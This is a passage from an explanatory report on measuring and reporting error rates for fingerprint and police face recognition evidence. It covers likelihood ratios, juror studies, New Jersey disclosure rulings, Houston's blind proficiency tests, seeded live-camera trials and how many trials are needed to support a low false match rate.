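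The size of a test also limits the ratio it can support. Suppose an expert reports a ratio of one million, and her method has made no false matches in 1,000 non-mated comparisons. At 95% confidence, its actual false match rate could be as high as about one in 330. Her test record alone supports a ratio of only a few hundred, and anything higher depends on her statistical model.

### The case for tested error rates

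In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology accepted that examiners could report a conclusion such as an identification, provided that tests on prints with known sources had shown how often such conclusions were wrong. For latent prints, it said that the false positive rate could be as high as one in 306 based on the FBI's study and one in 18 based on another laboratory's. Using measured error rates requires no model of how common particular features are, and it accounts for human mistakes as well as coincidental resemblance.

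The main objection is that one average error rate covers very different comparisons. Busey and Coon (2023), in *Not all identification conclusions are equal*, argue that fingerprint identifications vary in strength, although examiners report them all with the same word. A smudged mark would come with the same error rate as a clear one. Researchers could publish separate rates for easy and difficult marks, but someone would then have to decide which test comparisons resemble the case at hand, and Lund and Iyer point out that this choice is also subjective.

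The two approaches are compatible. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* calculates the likelihood ratio of an examiner's answer by dividing the share of mated pairs that received that answer by the share of non-mated pairs that received it. The table applies this calculation to the 2025 study of fingerprint examiners described earlier.

| Examiner's answer | Share of mated pairs | Share of non-mated pairs | Likelihood ratio |
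|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% | About 310 |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% | 1.4 |
| Mark of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% | 0.9 |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% | 0.06 |

An identification was strong evidence but far from certain. Excluding the one participant who made most of the false identifications would roughly double the ratio, which shows how much an average can depend on one person. An inconclusive answer was almost neutral, so a prosecutor should not present it as a partial match.

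The non-mated pairs in that study came from database searches, so the figure of 310 already accounts for close lookalikes. The correct prior odds to combine with it are the odds that a candidate from such a search is the person sought. Using the odds for a random member of the database would count the risk of a lookalike twice.

### The case for reporting only a lead

Many police policies avoid the question of strength by treating a face match as a lead that officers must confirm by other means. Prosecutors took a similar position in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a murder case before the New Jersey Supreme Court. They called face recognition an "investigatory tool" that they would not use at trial, and argued that it was therefore irrelevant to the prosecution. A lead-only policy has the advantage that nobody has to defend a number the police cannot justify.

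The objection is that the match still affects the rest of the case. It can determine whose photograph a witness sees and whose home officers search, even if no juror hears about it. The term "lead" also covers both a high-scoring match between two good portraits and a much weaker one, such as the match to a man whom South Wales Police arrested after the software ranked him 32nd.

An operator can tell the investigating officer the candidate's rank, the number of people searched, the quality of the probe and whether the search used a threshold. The operator already knows these facts, and reporting them requires no statistical model. Calculating a likelihood ratio does, and police can argue that no force has the data to do this reliably for a picture from a shop camera, and that the requirement for other evidence protects suspects. They are right that a badly calibrated number could do more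 harm than none.

These facts matter because searches for leads often use loose settings. Michael King, a biometrics expert who submitted a brief in the *Miles* case, explained that police may set a low threshold so that the software returns a full list. He added that the scores are not "tied to a statistical degree of confidence in the usual sense".

### Fingerprint wording

For most of the twentieth century, fingerprint examiners told courts that a mark came from the defendant and nobody else, and some claimed that their method had a zero error rate. Errors such as the one in the Mayfield case made those claims impossible to defend. The US Department of Justice still allows its own examiners to report an identification, but forbids them to claim that they have excluded every other person or that their method is infallible.

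The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) advised examiners to avoid words such as "match" and "identification", which imply that only one person could have left the mark. Examiners could instead report that two prints share a great deal of detail and have no differences that indicate they came from different fingers, while acknowledging that nobody knows how many other people have similar features.

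The US Defense Forensic Science Center's FRStat software is designed to help quantify the strength of fingerprint evidence. CSAFE and NIST assisted with its development and validation. FRStat compares the share of mated pairs with similarity scores as low as the case's or lower with the share of non-mated pairs with scores as high or higher. The result is not a true likelihood ratio, so it cannot simply replace the likelihood ratio in the odds formula.

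### How jurors understand the evidence

Careful wording helps only if it changes how much weight jurors give a match. Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, found that participants gave a match about the same weight whether the examiner reported it in simple terms or claimed near certainty. They gave it less weight when the examiner admitted that an error was possible, although explaining the method weakened this effect. If real jurors react in the same way, telling them about errors will affect their judgment more than replacing the word "identification".

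People can also misunderstand numerical statements of a match's strength. In *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015), 541 people judged a case with either DNA or shoeprint evidence. Stronger DNA evidence led to more guilty verdicts however the expert expressed its strength. With shoeprints, people responded to the strength of the evidence only when the expert said how often a random person's shoe would match, not when the expert used likelihood ratios or words. Many people also confused the probability of the evidence with the probability of guilt.

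Verbal scales avoid unfamiliar numbers but create other misunderstandings. European guidance allows examiners to translate likelihood ratios into phrases, and one published scale describes ratios between 1,000 and 10,000 as strong support. Yet a ratio just over 1,000 leaves odds of only about 1 to 16,500 that a suspect found in a national search is the source. Lund and Iyer point out that nobody can multiply prior odds by a phrase. In *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence*, Martire and colleagues (2013) found that some people took a statement of weak support for the prosecution as evidence of innocence.

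None of these experiments tested face recognition, and participants decided alone, without deliberating as a jury would. Still, the results suggest that an expert should show jurors what a likelihood ratio means for several prior odds, as in the first table above, instead of giving only the ratio.

### What current standards require

The international standard *Forensic sciences* (ISO, 2025) covers both the interpretation and the reporting of forensic evidence. The part on interpretation applies to all forensic disciplines, and to opinions based on human judgement as well as those from a statistical model. *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting* describes the standard's method of interpretation as the likelihood-ratio framework. Interpretation is unnecessary when an observation answers the question directly, as when a chemical test identifies a drug, but a comparison of two faces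 or a partial fingerprint does not give a direct answer.

ISO says the reporting part of its standard is meant to make reports accurate, clear, transparent, complete and impartial. The standard covers opinions used in investigations as well as in court, so it seems to include an operator's opinion that a candidate may be the person in a probe image. But ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding, so many police searches may not have to follow it.

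### What courts require police to disclose

A defendant cannot challenge a face search if he does not know it took place. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled in *State v. Arteaga* that a robbery defendant was entitled to 13 items, including the original probe image and any edited copies, the candidate list with its scores, the software's source code and error rates, and an explanation of whether those rates came from tests or real use.

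Arteaga won the ruling but did not get the information. Prosecutors said they could not provide details of the software, largely because the match had been made in another state, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial.

The state's highest court set a more flexible rule on 24 June 2026 in *Miles*. An informant had recognised a man in street footage, knew him by a nickname and gave police his Instagram name. An officer ran the profile picture through a face search, which returned Tybear Miles among other candidates. No witness identified Miles as the gunman. Prosecutors later produced two lists of ten candidates. Miles was eighth on one list, while five different pictures of him took the first five places on the other. Prosecutors did not explain the difference, and the State Police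 had no record of the request.

The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ruled that prosecutors must disclose which software and database police used, who ran the search and how. This includes the software's version, the probe image and any edits to it, and the other candidates the search returned. The court reasoned that the information could help the defendant, Miles, question the witnesses' identifications, criticise the investigation, or argue that someone else was guilty. It said that disclosing this information would be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases.

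If prosecutors show good reason to keep source code confidential, a defendant must show a specific need for it, and Miles's lawyer admitted that he did not yet know whether it would help. Treating source code differently is sensible, since the candidate list and the edited probe will usually reveal more about a false match than the code. The rule is weaker on error rates, because the court mentioned publicly available documents, which for most matchers describe laboratory tests and not police searches.

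*Miles* binds only New Jersey's courts, and Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, asks what protects defendants elsewhere. According to the Public Justice Center, prosecutors in Maryland told Craig Johnson only days before his robbery trial that police had identified him with face recognition, and they did not name the software or say whether it had produced other leads. The trial judge offered a postponement but refused to dismiss the case. An appeals court reversed the conviction on 6 August 2025, but Berman notes in *Criminal Conviction Reversed After State Failed to Timely & Fully Disclose* that the opinion is unreported, which limits its value as a precedent.

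Courts are also reconsidering fingerprint evidence. Five days after *Miles*, the same New Jersey court ruled in *State v. French G. Lee* (2026) that the trial judge in a burglary case should have held a hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence. The defendant had cited two national reports that questioned latent print analysis, and the judge could not rely instead on the fact that courts had accepted it for a century, as Ankney explains in *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*. The court left the conviction in place and took no position on whether the evidence was admissible. It appointed a retired judge, Carmen Messano, whose current term runs until 1 March 2027, to hear the experts.

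## How can error rates be measured in the field?

Agencies can measure field error rates by adding people or evidence of known identity to ordinary work, or by following real searches until the person's identity is established. Each method captures only some of the errors. Very low rates also take many trials to measure. A tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a false match to support a false match rate of one in 10,000.

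In real use, an investigation may end without anyone learning who was in the probe image, and when the system misses someone, there is no alert to check. The recorded outcome may also depend on an opinion. The live face recognition policy on Kent Police's website counts an alert as false when the operator judges that the two pictures show different people. If the operator is wrong, a wanted person is not stopped and the force records an error that the software did not make.

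Five methods get round part of this problem.

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers sent past live cameras | Misses | Recruiting people and logging every pass | Volunteers cooperate and have recent photographs |
| Known-answer probes in face searches | Misses and false leads, including reviewers' mistakes | Staging footage and stopping false leads in time | Staged pictures may be too clear |
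| Blind tests in crime laboratories | Errors by the whole laboratory | A separate quality team and help from police | Examiners may spot the tests |
| Outcome audits | Share of reported matches that are wrong | Following every case to its end | Many cases are never resolved |
| Reruns of old searches | Misses | Keeping the original probes and gallery | Solved cases tend to be the easy ones |

### Volunteers on the watchlist

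The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for British police, calls the hit rate in live use the "true recognition rate". A force can measure it only by "seeding": putting officers, staff or other known people on a special watchlist and counting how often they walk past.

Essex Police tested its live facial recognition system in the field with paid actors in a 2025 University of Cambridge study. At the force's threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory later found 89% at the same threshold by running its 2022 footage through Corsight's software. A force that relied on the 89% figure would expect to miss 11 of every 100 passes by wanted people, but the field test suggests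 it would miss about 49.

Chance can't explain a gap this large in any test with more than a few dozen passes, but the cause is unclear. The cameras, sites and perhaps the software version differed. Location alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because NPL's hit rates at that threshold ranged only from 84% to 93% across its five deployments.

The Cambridge test also found that the system recognised men more often than women, and Black participants more often than others. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* quotes Matt Bland, a criminologist and one of the researchers, as saying that an offender passing the cameras was more likely to be identified if he was Black. NPL also measured a higher hit rate for Black men (94%) than for white men (86%), but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

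Essex Police received the Cambridge results three months before NPL's, and paused its deployments while it waited. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the force also checked its own records and found no disparity between groups after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. This check could not test the Cambridge finding, which concerns who triggers an alert, because the records start only once an alert has occurred. The force also does not routinely collect data on the demographic make-up of its watchlists, so it cannot compare the demographics of the people it found with those of the people it was looking for.

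### Blind testing in Houston

Crime laboratories have long tested their examiners, but the examiners usually know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that the test samples also differ from casework in packaging and paperwork. For these reasons, the Houston Forensic Science Center, which serves the city's police, also disguises tests as real cases.

The programme began in 2015 with four samples in the toxicology section and expanded to latent prints in November 2016. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes the latent print procedure. The laboratory's quality team takes prints from five volunteers, labels them with invented names, and has the county sheriff's office load them into the regional fingerprint database. The volunteers then handle ordinary objects, such as sunglasses and knives. Each object gets a real police case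 number and the name of a cooperating officer, and passes through the police property room like any other evidence. One staff member lifts the prints, and an examiner searches for them in the database. After the examiners finish the set, the sheriff's office removes the invented records and the team starts again with five new volunteers.

Examiners sometimes recognise test samples. One spotted a test because "no one holds a crowbar like this". Toxicologists noticed that the handwriting on test forms was neater than police officers' usually is, so the quality team started writing with the wrong hand. The laboratory's director gives a $10 coffee card to anyone who correctly reports a test and collects a dollar for a wrong guess, which encourages staff to explain how they recognised it. By the end of 2018, examiners had completed 141 latent print test samples and recognised four of them as tests.

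The article reports that examiners completed all 141 successfully. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) covers 376 prints in 144 of the laboratory's blind cases. As described earlier, it found no false identifications, but 41% of the prints were not matched even though their sources were in the database. The two accounts probably cover many of the same cases. The laboratory seems to have judged whether examiners handled the search results correctly, while the researchers asked whether the whole process found the right person. The software listed that person among its top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time.

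The researchers also graded the prints with software that scores image quality.

| Print quality | Prints | Correct | Missed the source | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 133 | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Bad | 114 | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% |
| Ugly | 126 | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% |

A laboratory could therefore improve its score just by planting clearer prints. To apply the result to casework, it would need to know how many of its real marks fall into each quality grade. The lead researcher, Brett Gardner, suggested using quality scores to make test cases resemble real ones, according to CSAFE.

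Houston started the programme without a large budget increase, but it already had a quality team independent of the examiners, as well as case managers who act as intermediaries between the examiners and the police. Smaller laboratories often have neither. The number of tests is also limited. The laboratory aims for 5% of the caseload in each section except crime scene work, and Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) records 350 blind samples in 2024 across seven sections. Few of these test latent print comparison. The center's charts show no more than 12 blind comparisons in 2025, plus up to 29 tests of the second examiner's verification.

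### Applying the method to face searches

A police force could test retrospective face searches in much the same way. It would film volunteers on ordinary shop cameras, add older photographs of half of them to the gallery, and submit the stills as routine requests. Searches for the volunteers in the gallery would measure how often the system and its operator miss the right person, and searches for the others would measure how often an operator names someone else. Because anyone wrongly named would be a real person with a police record, somebody who knows about the test must intercept each result before an officer acts on it.

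The Policing Project, a research centre on police accountability, argues in *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical* that only a test using a police agency's own images, gallery, settings and reviewers can show how accurate its searches are. It notes that no agreed procedure for such a test exists. It wants a federal body such as NIST to write one, and a single state or national agency to run the mock trials that small police departments cannot afford.

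A cheaper method is to rerun old searches, using the original probe images, in cases where DNA, fingerprints or other evidence has since established who was in the picture. The force must first remove any photograph it took of the culprit after the crime, which would make the search too easy. It should also leave out cases that the face search itself helped to solve, because including them would favour cases in which the software had already succeeded. Even then, solved cases may have better pictures than unsolved ones, just as the fingerprint marks from solved FBI cases were much easier to match than those in the research collection.

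### Following every match to its outcome

An outcome audit starts from the matches that a system reported and records what became of each one. It is the most direct way to find out what share of matches are wrong. Its main weakness is unresolved cases. In an invented example, a force follows up 1,000 matches and establishes that 300 were right and 20 were wrong, but never learns the truth about the other 680. The share of wrong matches is 6% among the resolved cases, but could be anything from 2% to 70% among all 1,000. Investigators probably drop weak leads sooner than strong ones, so the resolved cases are not a fair sample. Properly investigating a random 100 of the unresolved matches would narrow the range far more than collecting another 1,000 incomplete records.

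Oswald, McCartney and colleagues argue in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, their response to the British government's consultation on new laws, that "arrests made" is too simple a measure of success if it ignores costs and later outcomes. They also cite Fussey and Murray's research on live deployments, which found that when staff disagreed about a match, they usually went along with the computer. An audit that relies on the operator's verdict would record many of those matches as correct.

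### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

If n comparisons produce no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate, p, is about 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Houston's blind tests produced no false identifications in 376 prints, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%, or one in 125. With only 12 comparisons, the rule gives an upper limit of 25% (the exact figure is 22%).

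Supporting a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without an error, and more if errors occur.

| Errors seen (in each group) | Trials needed for one overall rate | Trials needed for six groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 180,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 285,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 378,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 | 465,000 |

The last column assumes groups of equal size. If one group makes up 2% of the people who pass a camera, a force must scan 1.5 million faces to include 30,000 from that group. Testing six groups separately also raises the chance that at least one will pass by luck. If every group's true rate were just above one in 10,000, at least one group would show no errors 26% of the time. Reducing that risk to 5% takes about 48,000 trials per group, or 287,000 in total.

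Even a good system can fail. One with a true error rate of one in 100,000 has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 trials in one group without an error, but only a 17% chance of doing so in all six groups.

The rule assumes independent trials, and repeated passes by the same people are not independent. NPL tested Corsight's software with a watchlist of 180,000 images and saw no false alerts in 3,988 passes at a threshold of 63. The rule gives a limit of about one false alert in 1,300 passes. But only 401 people made those passes, and a person who resembles somebody on the watchlist may set off an alert every time. Counting people instead of passes gives a limit of one in 134.

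Ordinary deployments scan far more faces. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that 353,000 faces had been scanned since April 2026 without a false match. If these were all different people and staff classified every alert correctly, the false match rate is below about one in 118,000. For a group that made up 2% of those faces, the upper limit would be much higher, at about one in 2,400.

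Measuring a hit rate takes a much smaller sample because misses are common. About 420 independent passes are enough to measure a rate near 89% to within 3 percentage points. Seeded volunteers are therefore a practical way to measure misses, while false alerts are best counted in ordinary deployments, with a reliable check on each alert.

### What agencies must record and publish

Rules differ in what they require agencies to measure and who sees the results.

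| Rule | What it covers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| College of Policing guidance | True recognition rate and false alert rate in live use | The senior officer responsible for the deployment |
| EU AI Act | Police use of live and retrospective identification; suppliers' stated accuracy | Regulators and buyers |
| Washington State's 2020 law | False match rate, effects on protected groups, and a response to independently measured error rates above 1% | The public |
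| Detroit's police policy | Weekly numbers of searches and leads | A civilian police board |

The College of Policing suggests a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most situations. Scanning about 3,000 faces without a false alert would be enough to support that rate, so a force can meet the guideline within a day and still know little about its system. The College gives no target for the true recognition rate, and warns that raising this rate too far can produce more false alerts than staff can handle.

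The EU's AI Act largely prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*). Police must notify regulators of each use allowed as an exception. For retrospective searches, they must document each use in the police file and report annually to regulators. Suppliers of high-risk systems must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. These duties would produce a record of use, but not a field error rate. The EU has provisionally agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, according to Biometric Update.

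Washington's law comes closer because it also requires agencies to test a system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects. But a limit of 1% means little unless the agency specifies the denominator, because one wrong match per 100 searches is a very different standard from one per 100 alerts.

Britain is still developing its new rules for face recognition and similar technologies. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced an independent watchdog for police use, which will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. A statutory code will set standards for police, a separate code will cover businesses, and all such technology will need independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The announcement includes no duty to publish error rates. A laboratory test could satisfy the bias requirement, although the Cambridge study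 found a disparity in the field that NPL's later test did not establish. Oswald and colleagues propose stricter rules, under which a force could not run retrospective searches without registering its evaluation results, and the code would govern changes to thresholds and specify which error rates forces monitor.

For now, the ICO, the data protection regulator, provides much of the outside scrutiny. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* that by August 2026 it had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Muncaster reports that compliance was better for live than for retrospective face recognition, and that forces needed to improve their records, senior oversight and checks on accuracy and bias. The ICO audits how a force manages data and does not measure its error rate, but a force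 with poor records cannot carry out an outcome audit. In research for the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police use, more than named officer training or safeguards against bias.

### A minimum record for a published error rate

Two figures from Essex Police show how easily a number can be misapplied without its context. In its impact assessment, the force promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts even between groups, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this setting came from NPL's test of NEC's software, which Essex does not use. The force later said that lowering its threshold to 51 would raise the false alert rate by 0.23 percentage points. That matches NPL's results for a watchlist of 180,000 images. With 1,800 images, the increase would be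 about a hundredth as large, which weakens the case against the lower threshold.

The sources above suggest that a published field error rate should come with at least the following data.

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Counts of errors and of faces, searches or matches | To tell a rate per face from a rate per alert, and to calculate an upper limit |
| Number of different people, if known | Repeated passes are not independent trials |
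| Software version, threshold and gallery size | The rate may not apply to any other setting |
| Dates, sites and type of image | Hit rates vary with conditions |
| Whether the count comes before or after human review | A reviewer can remove errors or add them |
| How staff established the truth, and how many cases remain unresolved | An operator's opinion is weaker proof than a confirmed identity |
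| Miss rate from a seeded or blind test at the same setting | A system that recognises nobody makes no false matches |
| The same counts for each demographic group | An average can hide a much higher rate in a small group |

South Wales Police say they have had no false alerts "for several years", according to Computer Weekly. A reader who knew how many faces they had scanned could calculate an upper limit on the false alert rate. The results of a seeded test would also help the reader judge how many wanted people the cameras missed.
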